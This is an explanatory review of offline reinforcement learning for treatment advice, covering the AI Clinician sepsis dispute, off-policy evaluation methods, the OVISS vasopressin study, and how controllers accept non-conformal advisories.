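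In that second group, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have received one 30% of the time under the policy. The doctors' vasopressor dose was close to the recommended one 58% of the time, and their fluid dose 36% of the time. The developers estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and that of the policy at 84.5. They found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, and concluded that the policy's choices were on average reliably better than the doctors'.

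Ignoring the discount, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 22%, and 84.5 to about 8%. This would be an extraordinary improvement. The developers noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. Critics dispute the method behind the estimate.

In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues argue that clinicians often balance short-term and long-term goals poorly, which could explain why so many might be giving the wrong doses. A doctor may give repeated doses of fluid to correct low blood pressure and low urine output, although the extra fluid can damage the organs later. A policy rewarded only for survival receives no reward for improving the numbers on the monitor. Komorowski and colleagues also cite a randomised trial, published after the AI Clinician, in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved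 the control of shock. The trial supports the direction of the policy's advice, but control of shock is itself a short-term result.

One objection was that nearly two-thirds of the patients had received no vasopressor and so did not need the program's help. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this treats doctors' decisions as the gold standard, and that an algorithm may suggest new or infrequent treatments. But they defend the policy's safety by arguing the opposite, that it chooses only among treatments doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action.

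The AI Clinician is therefore partly a conservative policy. It can recommend to all doctors a treatment that only a minority use, but it cannot discover one that nobody has tried. The restriction is fairly loose, since in the other 237 states at most 5% of decisions matched the recommendation. The training data contain roughly 197,000 four-hour periods for 18,750 combinations of state and action, an average of about 10 each, so some of the advice probably depends on very few patients.

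Komorowski and colleagues checked the patient model used to train the policy. They simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment with doses that followed the doctors' habits. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary care, but much weaker evidence about the policy's own doses, because the average mostly reflects common treatments. Komorowski and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept that is far from ready for use on patients.

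### When optimisation beats imitation

The developers of the AI Clinician described most of the treatment decisions in their records as suboptimal, and a policy that imitated the records would reproduce those decisions. A policy that balances estimated value against closeness to the records does better, but *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that there is also a limit to how well it can perform.

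The reason is easy to see with one dose. Suppose the best dose is 0 on some scale, doctors give 2, and the value of a dose a is −a². A policy that maximises

w × value − (distance from the doctors' dose)²

recommends a dose of 2 ÷ (1 + w). With w = 1 the recommendation is 1, and with w = 9 it is 0.2. It never reaches 0, even if the program knows every value exactly. The paper's experiment used a similar problem with two-dimensional actions, and policies with three common kinds of penalty all settled between the recorded actions and the best one. A method that only bars rare actions has no such ceiling, provided that the best action is common enough to pass.

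The same paper also identifies a risk in removing the penalty. It proves that the smallest achievable error in fitting the values grows as a policy moves further from the recorded behaviour. It therefore proposes a modest change. When the learned policy's action points more directly than the recorded one towards higher estimated value, the program imitates the learned policy's action instead, giving it less weight if its estimated value is unusual for that state. This raised a simulated hopping robot's score from 98.0 to 111.6 with one standard method, but with another method the score on a running task fell from 95.8 to 93.1.

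Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare optimisation and imitation more generally ("behavioural cloning" is the technical name for imitation). They derive a limit on how far each method falls short of the best possible policy, when the total reward is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are:

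imitation: (C − 1) · H + S · H/N

conservative reinforcement learning: √(C · S · H/N) + C · S · H/N

Here S is the number of states, N is the number of records, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the number of steps over which rewards matter. C measures how well the records cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, of how often the pair occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the records. If the best policy produced the records, C is 1.

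As the number of records grows, the limit for reinforcement learning shrinks to zero, while the first term in the limit for imitation stays the same. More data help an imitator copy its demonstrators more accurately, but not outperform them. With perfect demonstrators, the first term is zero and imitation has the smaller limit. Kumar and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a substantially better one in that case. If no doctor ever takes the best action, C is infinite and neither limit guarantees anything. The mathematical case for optimisation therefore supports deviating only within the range of what some people already do.

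Kumar and colleagues identify two features of a problem that favour optimisation. One is that it has only a few critical decisions, where nearly every available action would turn out badly. Their example is steering through open space towards a narrow doorway. In the open, many directions will do, and a program that learns from rewards can find them quickly, while an imitator copies the demonstrator's poorer choices too. At the doorway, both methods need to do what the expert did. Treating sepsis may be similar, if the exact dose matters little in most four-hour periods and a great deal in a few.

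The other feature is noise in the demonstrations. Experts make few mistakes, so their records contain little about how to recover from one. Kumar and colleagues gave an imitator expert records of a simulated robot arm, and gave conservative Q-learning the same number of records from a noisier version of the expert. On three tasks, the imitator succeeded in 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of attempts, and conservative Q-learning in 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4%. However, the mistakes came from noise that the researchers added to a scripted expert. Doctors usually depart from their normal treatment for a reason, often because the patient looks worse, and this makes the results much harder to interpret.

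The advantage was far smaller when the demonstrators were skilled humans. The next comparison uses four tasks for a simulated robot hand, with both methods learning from the same human demonstrations:

| Task | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning, untuned | Conservative Q-learning, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Pen | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
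| Relocating an object | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each figure is an average of three runs, and the margins of error for imitation and the tuned method overlap in every task. Without tuning, the optimising method did worse than imitation on the three tasks that either method could do. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Imitation and reinforcement learning scored almost the same on expert data (63.31 and 63.39 in one dataset), but reinforcement learning led by 54.61 to 49.71 on a dataset of mixed quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends imitation as the first comparison in any study of this kind. If a more elaborate method cannot beat imitation, the records may not contain enough information to improve on it, or the method may be fitting errors in its own estimates.

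The gains are larger in driving. In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained imitators and a conservative Q-learning policy on the same recordings of human driving, then tested them in a simulator on 1,000 new scenarios. The Q-learning policy succeeded 3.2 times as often as the best imitator and had 7.4 times fewer collisions. An imitator's small steering errors carry the car into positions absent from the recordings, where its errors grow. The Q-learning policy could recover because it had learned from a reward for following the route, keeping a safe distance and driving smoothly.

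This is one preprint by an independent researcher, and it overstates what a doctor or controller would gain from optimised advice, for two reasons. When a policy only advises, a person chooses each action and can correct the drift that makes an imitation policy fail when it drives by itself. The preprint also compares its policy with a program that copies humans badly, rather than with the humans themselves, but advice is useful only if it improves on what the operator would have done without it.

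### Recombining parts of different records

Optimisation can improve on every demonstrator if each does a different part of the task well. In an invented case, two hospitals treat the same number of similar patients in shock. If treatment doesn't restore a patient's blood pressure, the chance of survival is 40% in either hospital.

- Hospital A starts a vasopressor early, which restores blood pressure in 80% of patients. It then keeps giving large amounts of fluid, and 60% of those patients survive. Its overall survival rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%.
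- Hospital B begins with fluid alone, which restores blood pressure in 50% of patients. It then restricts fluid, and 90% of those patients survive. Its overall survival rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%.

An imitator trained on both hospitals would achieve the average survival rate, 60.5%. One trained only on the better hospital would achieve 65%. A program that learns values works backwards from the outcome. Among patients with restored blood pressure, restricting fluid has the higher value, 0.9, so the program assigns 0.9 to that state. It then compares the first treatments. Fluid alone has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and an early vasopressor has a value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The resulting policy starts the vasopressor early and then restricts fluid. Its expected survival rate is 80%, although neither hospital ever treated a patient this way.

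Kumar and colleagues find that this ability matters most in long tasks. They also prove that imitating only the most successful records is not a full substitute for reinforcement learning. In the worst case, the imitator's shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas the shortfall of reinforcement learning on noisy records that cover the best policy well grows only with the square root of the length.

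The recombined policy can work only if patients with restored blood pressure are alike regardless of how it was restored. In the example, they may differ. Hospital B's patients have already received a lot of fluid, which could be why restricting it helps them. Hospital A's patients have received less, so restricting it might harm them. The program can distinguish the two groups only if the state includes the fluid already given. The AI Clinician's variables include fluid balance, but it sorts all septic patients into 750 states, so patients with quite different histories will often share one.

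### Conditions that favour deviation

Wide variation in practice without evidence to justify it, as in the steroid decisions in the first section, is one reason to expect that some current treatment is wrong. If similar patients receive opposite treatments and one is better, some patients are getting the worse one. Variation also provides the comparisons that a program needs. Komorowski and colleagues gave the variability of sepsis care as a motive for the AI Clinician, which they hoped would narrow that care to a more rational set of choices.

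Doctors' treatment decisions can differ a good deal without much effect on their patients. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested this in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, using hourly records of 33,779 septic patients. They trained 81 models to predict how three illness scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models used the patient's condition, some used the doses of fluid and vasopressor, and some used both. If the doses make a visible difference, models that use both should predict better than those that use the condition alone.

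The doses hardly affected how accurately the models predicted the scores. When Park and colleagues replaced the true doses with zeros, or with doses shuffled at random, the average error stayed within 0.1 standard deviations for one score and 0.05 for the other two. In a separate test, models could not predict the doctors' doses well from the patients' condition, so the doses did vary among similar patients. Park and colleagues conclude that the variation may be too small to measurably change outcomes, perhaps because a range of doses works about equally well. In that case, a policy's preference for one dose in the range is mostly noise, and following it would bring little benefit or harm.

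Park and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the doses properly, or that filling in missing data may have made patients look more alike than they were. Their test is also not very sensitive to effects that would matter in medicine. Suppose half of all patients receive a treatment that reduces deaths from 20% to 18%. This would be a major advance for a large hospital system, but knowing who received the treatment would reduce the average squared error in predicting death by less than 0.1%. The finding is therefore compatible with real gains from deviating from human practice, but a program has to detect those gains in the same noisy records.

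The case for deviating from human practice is also stronger when the objective can be measured. Survival for 90 days is easy to verify and important to patients, although it ignores disability among survivors. When nobody can quantify the aim, a system trained to maximise a reward will maximise the wrong one, while a system trained to imitate people will at least reflect some of their unstated aims.

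Deviation is also safer when there is a trustworthy simulator, because developers can test a policy's unusual actions many times before anyone relies on them. Engineers developed the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X this way, but no comparable simulator exists for sepsis.

The board game Go meets both of these last conditions and offers some evidence that people can learn from a program that plays differently from them. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs appeared over the following year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It measured the quality of each move by using a superhuman program, KataGo, to compare the chance of winning after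 that move with the chance after KataGo's own preferred move. Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. A move counted as novel if it was the first in a game to produce a sequence that no earlier game contained. Before the programs appeared, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which left novel moves about 0.10 points worse.

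Memorisation cannot explain all of the improvement. Quality also rose among the 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position that the players have never seen. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a second study, of nearly 750,000 moves, in which players made better decisions when they used strategies that a program had suggested. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. Their study has no comparison group, because every professional had access to the programs at about the same time.

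Deviating from human practice is easy to justify in Go because every game has a winner, the rules determine exactly what each move does, and the board shows the full position. Programs can play millions of games against themselves without harming anyone, and a player who tries a bad new move loses only a game. KataGo could assess each unfamiliar move by simulating 10,000 continuations, but a doctor considering an unfamiliar dose has no comparable way to test it.

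## Can past records show that a deviation is better?

Off-policy evaluation uses the records of past patients to estimate how they would have fared under a policy that nobody followed. It can be fairly precise when the policy makes nearly the same decisions as the doctors. As their decisions diverge, fewer records are relevant to the estimate.

### Reweighting past patients

The usual method is importance sampling. It gives a patient more weight if the new policy was more likely than the doctors to choose the treatment the patient received, and less weight if it was less likely.

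Suppose 100 similar patients each needed one treatment decision. Doctors gave fluid to 70, of whom 49 survived. They gave a vasopressor to the other 30, of whom 24 survived. Overall, 73% survived. A new policy would give fluid to 40% of such patients and a vasopressor to 60%.

1. Each patient who received fluid gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57.
2. Each patient who received a vasopressor gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2.
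3. The weighted number of survivors is 49 × 0.57 + 24 × 2 = 76, so the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 76%.

When a patient needs a series of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ b(a₂|s₂)] × …

estimated value = (1/N) · Σ w · R

Here N is the number of patients and R is each patient's total reward. The estimate is right on average if doctors sometimes take each action that the policy might take, and the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

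Most sepsis policies recommend a single action in each state, so π is either 1 or 0. A single disagreement between the clinician and the policy therefore makes the patient's weight zero and removes the patient from the calculation. The next table shows the effect on 18,000 patients with 18 decisions each, assuming every decision has the same independent chance of matching the policy.

| Agreement on each decision | Records that match throughout | Patients left of 18,000 |
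|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.7% | 7,150 |
| 90% | 15.0% | 2,702 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 324 |
| 70% | 0.16% | 29 |
| 30% | 0.00000004% | 0 |

If 20% of the matching patients died, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points with 324 patients and 15 points with 29. Even for a policy that agrees with doctors on 70% of decisions, 18,000 records are too few to show whether it would save lives.

Real decisions are not independent: a stable patient's treatment may match the policy at every step, while the treatment of a patient in crisis rarely does. Gottesman and colleagues found that only 25 of 3,855 test patients, on average, had received exactly what a learned policy recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

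### Getting more from the same records

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

estimated value = Σ w · R ÷ Σ w

This makes the estimate an average of observed outcomes, so it can't fall outside their range. Without this change, Gottesman and colleagues obtained values many orders of magnitude beyond the possible limits of −100 and +100. However, the change introduces a bias that can be large when few records match. If only one patient matches and that patient survives, the estimated survival rate is 100%.

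A few large weights can also dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this as the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

In the example with one decision, the 100 patients are worth 70. If 99 had a weight of 1 and one had a weight of 100, the 100 patients would be worth about 4. Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler definition, the number of patients with a weight above zero. The formula can never give more than that number, so it would give at most 25 for their data.

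Doubly robust estimators add a model that predicts outcomes. They start with the model's prediction for the new policy, then use the matching records to correct it. For one decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of

Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) + w · [r − Q(s, recorded action)]

Suppose the new policy gives all 100 patients a vasopressor, and the model predicts that 85% will survive. Only the 30 patients who received one count toward the correction, each with a weight of 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33. At the predicted rate, 25.5 of them would survive, but 24 did. The correction is 3.33 × (24 − 25.5) ÷ 100 = −0.05, which lowers the estimate to 80%, the observed survival rate among those 30.

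With enough data, a doubly robust estimator gives the right answer if either the model or the estimate of the doctors' probabilities is right. But if no records match, there is no correction, and the estimate is just the model's prediction. In the sepsis data, that prediction was far too high. Gottesman and colleagues calculate that a value of 50 would mean no deaths, yet their model put the learned policy's value at about 70. A doubly robust estimator that used this model rated the policy above the doctors, while an estimator without the model showed no clear advantage for the policy.

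All the methods that use weights also need estimates of the doctors' probabilities, and small errors in these estimates multiply. If doctors choose an action 80% of the time and the estimate is 70%, each ratio is too large by a factor of 1.14. After 18 such decisions, the weight is 11 times too large.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), used weighted importance sampling to calculate values of 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. To avoid weights of zero, they let the policy take the recommended action 99% of the time and divided the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but some have very little weight. If doctors chose two actions equally often and the policy recommends one of them, a patient who received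 the other has about 1/2,400 of the weight of an otherwise identical patient who received the recommended one.

The developers also kept the policy fixed and estimated the doctors' probabilities in 500 different ways. The policy's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of these tests, and its advantage was less clear in the rest.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the published results, oddly, a policy of never giving anyone fluid or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues also found that never treating patients looked best under one of their weighted estimators.

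In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and untreated, and 5% of them die. The other 400 are severely ill and all receive treatment, and 40% of them die. Overall mortality is 19%. A policy of treating nobody matches only the 600 mild cases, so its estimated mortality is 5%. The estimate leaves out the severely ill because the records contain none who went untreated.

Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician benefits from the same flaw and that its policy "does not get graded on the tough cases". When patients die despite the best available care, their deaths count against the doctors but hardly against a policy that would have treated them differently.

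In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation for the policy of never treating, but not for their own policy, the AI Clinician. They argue that if the AI Clinician had benefited from a bias towards untreated, healthier patients, it would mostly recommend no treatment. Instead, it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

This reply is only partly convincing. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor for the sickest patients and still get most of its score from milder cases, where it agrees with doctors that little treatment is needed. The short stays of the 25 matching patients suggest that this happens, although those patients matched a similar policy, not the AI Clinician. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also co-wrote the paper that reports these stays.

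Komorowski and colleagues also concede that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ, whichever was right. They acknowledge that both weighted importance sampling and its confidence intervals may be biased. This leaves little support for a 28-point advantage, since any advantage has to come from decisions where the two differ.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the AI Clinician, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, 40% of whom died. The best policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to a mortality of roughly 30%. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during long periods of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object, fairly, that the recreation used different patients and a different model, and that one hand-picked patient proves nothing about the original system. They add that this patient's doctors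 had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances.

More generally, four-hour summaries can remove the reason for a treatment, even when it was in the original chart. A patient's blood pressure may collapse and then recover after a doctor starts a vasopressor, all within four hours. The average for that period can look normal, so the patient seems not to have needed the drug. Komorowski and colleagues agree that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise with the amount of data available.

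### Why patients who match a policy survive more often

The developers' other evidence was the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. Mortality rises as the dose given moves further above or below the recommended dose, so the graph is U-shaped, with its lowest point where the two doses match.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive much larger doses and die more often, whereas most recommended doses are small, so a large gap between the dose given and the dose recommended mostly identifies patients who were very ill. The AI Clinician's graph also averages the gap over the whole stay, a weakness that Komorowski and colleagues point out. A patient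 who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less therefore counts as a perfect match.

Survival can differ between patients whose treatment matched the policy and those whose treatment didn't, even if treatment has no effect. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are stable and 200 are unstable, with death rates of 10% and 50% whatever the doctors do. Doctors match the policy for 70% of the stable patients but only 20% of the unstable ones, who need more improvisation.

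| | Stable | Unstable | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment matched the policy | 560 | 40 | 76 | 12.7% |
| Treatment differed | 240 | 160 | 104 | 26.0% |

Patients whose treatment matched the policy were half as likely to die, although following the policy helped none of them. If the records show who was unstable, an analyst can compare stable and unstable patients separately, and the difference disappears. If they don't, the difference remains even with more records of the same kind. This is unmeasured confounding, in which something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome.

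Intensive care records leave out a good deal of the information doctors use, such as how a patient looks, what an ultrasound of the heart showed, or how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip. Importance sampling and doubly robust estimators can't correct for these omissions because they compare patients only by what is in the state.

### The OVISS study of vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough recent attempt to deal with these problems. It used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start vasopressin, a hormone that doctors add when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, isn't enough. The study derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. All the patients had septic shock and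 were already receiving norepinephrine. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommended either starting vasopressin or not starting it.

In the external hospitals, its recommendations differed widely from what doctors did:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
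| Organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
| Blood lactate (mmol/L, higher is worse) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The figures below the first row are medians. The rule starts the drug only slightly sooner but in far more patients, many of whom are less ill than the patients doctors chose to treat.

Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule's average reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian patients held back for testing, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, which is too wide to be informative.

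The other analysis compared hours when the doctor's action agreed with the rule with hours when it didn't. It gave extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition, so that the two groups resembled each other on everything measured. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds ratio was 0.47 for needing a kidney machine and 1.00, meaning no difference, for needing a ventilator.

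Few patients started vasopressin in the hour the rule recommended. Doctors started the drug at some point in 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but in only 338 of them (14%) did they start it in the same hour as the rule. Those 338 are roughly 4% of all patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin. The odds ratio also counts an hour as agreement when the rule didn't recommend starting the drug and the doctor didn't start it, so it doesn't compare patients who started on the rule's schedule with those who didn't.

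### Could something unmeasured explain the result?

Kalimouttou and colleagues did several checks for unmeasured confounding. One was the E-value, which is how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for the whole result. For a relative risk RR, inverted if it is below 1, the formula is

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

When deaths are common, an odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk, and a standard correction is to take its square root. This turns 0.81 into 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted, and gives the study's reported E-value of 1.46. To account for the whole association, a hidden cause would have to make agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely and change the risk of death by a factor of 1.46, beyond the effects of the measured variables. The same calculation for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, gives 1.27. A hidden cause of that strength would be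 enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

Medical factors can easily be that strong. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes a later study in which patients who started vasopressin when they were receiving 28 µg of norepinephrine a minute had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9 µg. This is a relative risk of about 1.4 by the square-root rule. OVISS measured norepinephrine, but not the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, either of which might matter as much.

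The researchers also ran falsification tests, which look for effects where none should exist. In one, they checked whether agreement with the rule was related to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is reassuring about mistakes in the analysis but is little evidence against confounding, because how ill patients are barely affects whether they die in an odd or an even hour.

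The other test replaced the learned rule with an arbitrary one, which was to start vasopressin two hours after shock begins. Patients whose treatment agreed with this rule showed no apparent benefit either (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is better evidence, since it suggests that following an arbitrary rule doesn't in itself make patients look healthier, but it can't exclude a hidden cause tied specifically to the learned rule.

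The result also depended on the researchers' choices. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1 (no effect). The association was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour periods or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. In the largest external dataset, adding information about the hospital and the intensive care unit gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01).

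The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive care research, criticises the reward. Death subtracts 20 points and each hour survived adds 1, with extra points for improvements in measurements such as lactate. Without those extra points, a patient who recovers enough to leave after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44. The 31-point advantage also cannot be read as lives saved, because preventing every death would avoid a penalty of only 20 points per patient.

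The Bottom Line also criticizes the study's methods. Unlike the conservative methods described earlier, the learning algorithm didn't penalize actions that doctors never took in a given state. The weights depend on estimates of how likely doctors were to choose each action, but the study doesn't report how accurate those estimates were. Because the rule differs so much from practice, a few patients would have had very large weights. The researchers capped these, which makes the estimate more stable but adds a bias of unknown size. They also didn't make their data available.

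ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the sepsis section of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, is more favorable, calling the study outstanding and its methods robust. The study's checks go well beyond those for the AI Clinician, but moderate confounding could still explain the association of 0.81.

### Comparison with trials and later studies

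Randomised trials avoid confounding because they assign the drug by chance. Two large trials, VASST in 2008 and VANISH in 2016, compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in septic shock, and according to ESICM neither found a survival benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret studies like OVISS, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) across trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. It calls the benefit in OVISS higher than expected and advises caution.

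The gap is smaller than it looks, because one figure is an odds ratio and the other a relative risk. The square-root correction converts the odds ratio of 0.81 to a relative risk of 0.90, which is inside the trials' interval. The trials also tested vasopressin as a treatment for everyone eligible, without an hourly rule to decide who should get it and when. They therefore don't refute the OVISS rule, but they give little reason to expect a large effect.

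One result from VASST does favour earlier use. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* reports that among patients on less than 15 µg of norepinephrine a minute, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of the comparison group. The trial's investigators had defined this subgroup in advance, but Kalimouttou and colleagues give a p-value of 0.10 for the difference in effect between less and more severe shock, so that difference may be due to chance.

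Observational studies of vasopressin timing have produced conflicting results. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* (Xu, Cai and Zheng, 2023) compared patients who started vasopressin early, at a norepinephrine dose below 0.25 µg/kg/min, with those who started at or above that dose. The early group had lower 28-day mortality. But patients in the other group had already deteriorated enough to need the higher dose, so the groups differed in more than timing.

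The study by Sacha and colleagues that Rimawi describes examined 1,409 patients who received vasopressin. After the researchers adjusted for norepinephrine dose and lactate, the time since shock began had no significant association with death. This doesn't directly contradict OVISS, because the OVISS rule depends on the patient's condition as well as that time. The study's patients also came from two of the databases that OVISS used for validation, so it isn't independent evidence.

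The kidney benefit also did not appear in a study of a different patient group. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk* studied patients with cirrhosis who were receiving norepinephrine, some of whom did not have sepsis. It imitated a trial by fixing who was eligible, when follow-up began and what counted as treatment before the analysis. It compared starting vasopressin within six hours with withholding it for those six hours, and gave most weight to patients who might plausibly have received either. Early vasopressin was not associated with less need for a kidney machine, and the result was similar in a second database. Unmeasured confounding may affect this study too.

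### Small deviations and large ones

Past records are most informative about a policy that differs only slightly from what doctors already do. Suppose there are 18,000 patients, and at each of 18 decisions doctors give fluid 70% of the time and a vasopressor 30% of the time. If a new policy changes the split to 65% and 35%, the effective sample size is about 14,500. With an even split, it falls to about 780. If the policy always chooses the vasopressor, practically no record matches it. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend policies that give some probability to several actions and stay fairly close to what physicians do. They think the realistic aim is to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

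The number of decisions matters as much as the size of the change. Giving hydrocortisone early to every patient in septic shock would be a large deviation, but it involves only one decision. In the study by Soni and colleagues, 1,294 patients would match that policy, which could be enough to estimate survival quite precisely. The estimate would be most trustworthy where the choice had depended on which doctor was on duty rather than on the patient's condition, because the treated and untreated patients would then be more alike.

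Keeping a deviation small limits the damage from confounding. Suppose the vasopressor is truly 4 points worse than fluid, but a hidden difference between patients makes it look 6 points better than fluid. A policy that raises its use from 30% to 35% appears to gain 0.3 points but actually loses 0.2. A policy that always uses it appears to gain 4.2 points but actually loses 2.8. The estimate has the wrong sign in both cases, but the cautious policy does much less harm before anyone notices the error.

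Developers can at least check whether their evaluation method would detect a bad policy. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, re-examined learned sepsis policies with several rewards and evaluation methods, and argues for comparing them with simple rules and ordinary prediction models. If a method scores a policy of treating nobody above the doctors' actual decisions, as happened with the AI Clinician, its score for a learned policy deserves little trust. A method that passes this check could still be wrong about a treatment that doctors almost never give.

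When a policy departs far from human practice over many decisions, past records can identify a treatment worth testing and suggest which patients to test it on, but they cannot show that the treatment is better. Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule to treat patients.

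## Do operators accept advice less when it deviates from their own practice?

A better recommendation helps only if the doctor or air traffic controller acts on it. Operators might reject unusual advice simply because it is unusual, or they could reject it because it is often also harder to understand, badly suited to the job or poorly supported by evidence. Separating these reasons requires an experiment that varies only how far the advice departs from the operator's habits. The closest attempt comes from air traffic control, where researchers disguised controllers' own past decisions as advice from a machine.

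### Controllers judging their own solutions

Controllers who manage aircraft at cruising height must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft on course to violate this rule are in conflict. The controller can resolve the conflict by changing one aircraft's heading, speed or altitude, and several solutions usually work. An advisory is a single recommended solution, which the controller may follow, alter or reject. Its conformance is how closely it matches the solution that particular controller would have chosen.

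Westin's doctoral thesis *Strategic Conformance* (2017) describes the main experiment of MUFASA, a European project on air traffic automation. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part.

1. Each controller first worked through 16 two-minute traffic scenarios without help. There were really only four, each with one planned conflict. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points, so that controllers met the same conflict four times without recognising it.
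2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories.
3. The same controllers then returned and handled the scenarios with what they believed was an automated assistant. When an advisory appeared, they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.
4. Half of the advisories repeated the controller's own earlier solution. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently, by moving the other aircraft, changing speed instead of heading, or turning the other way.

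The colleagues' solutions, which the researchers called non-conformal, were all safe and workable. They deviated from one controller's habits but stayed within what trained controllers do. The display and the supposed source were the same for both kinds of advisory, so neither can explain a difference in acceptance.

| | Own solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
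| Agreement rating (standardised) | +0.234 | −0.234 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

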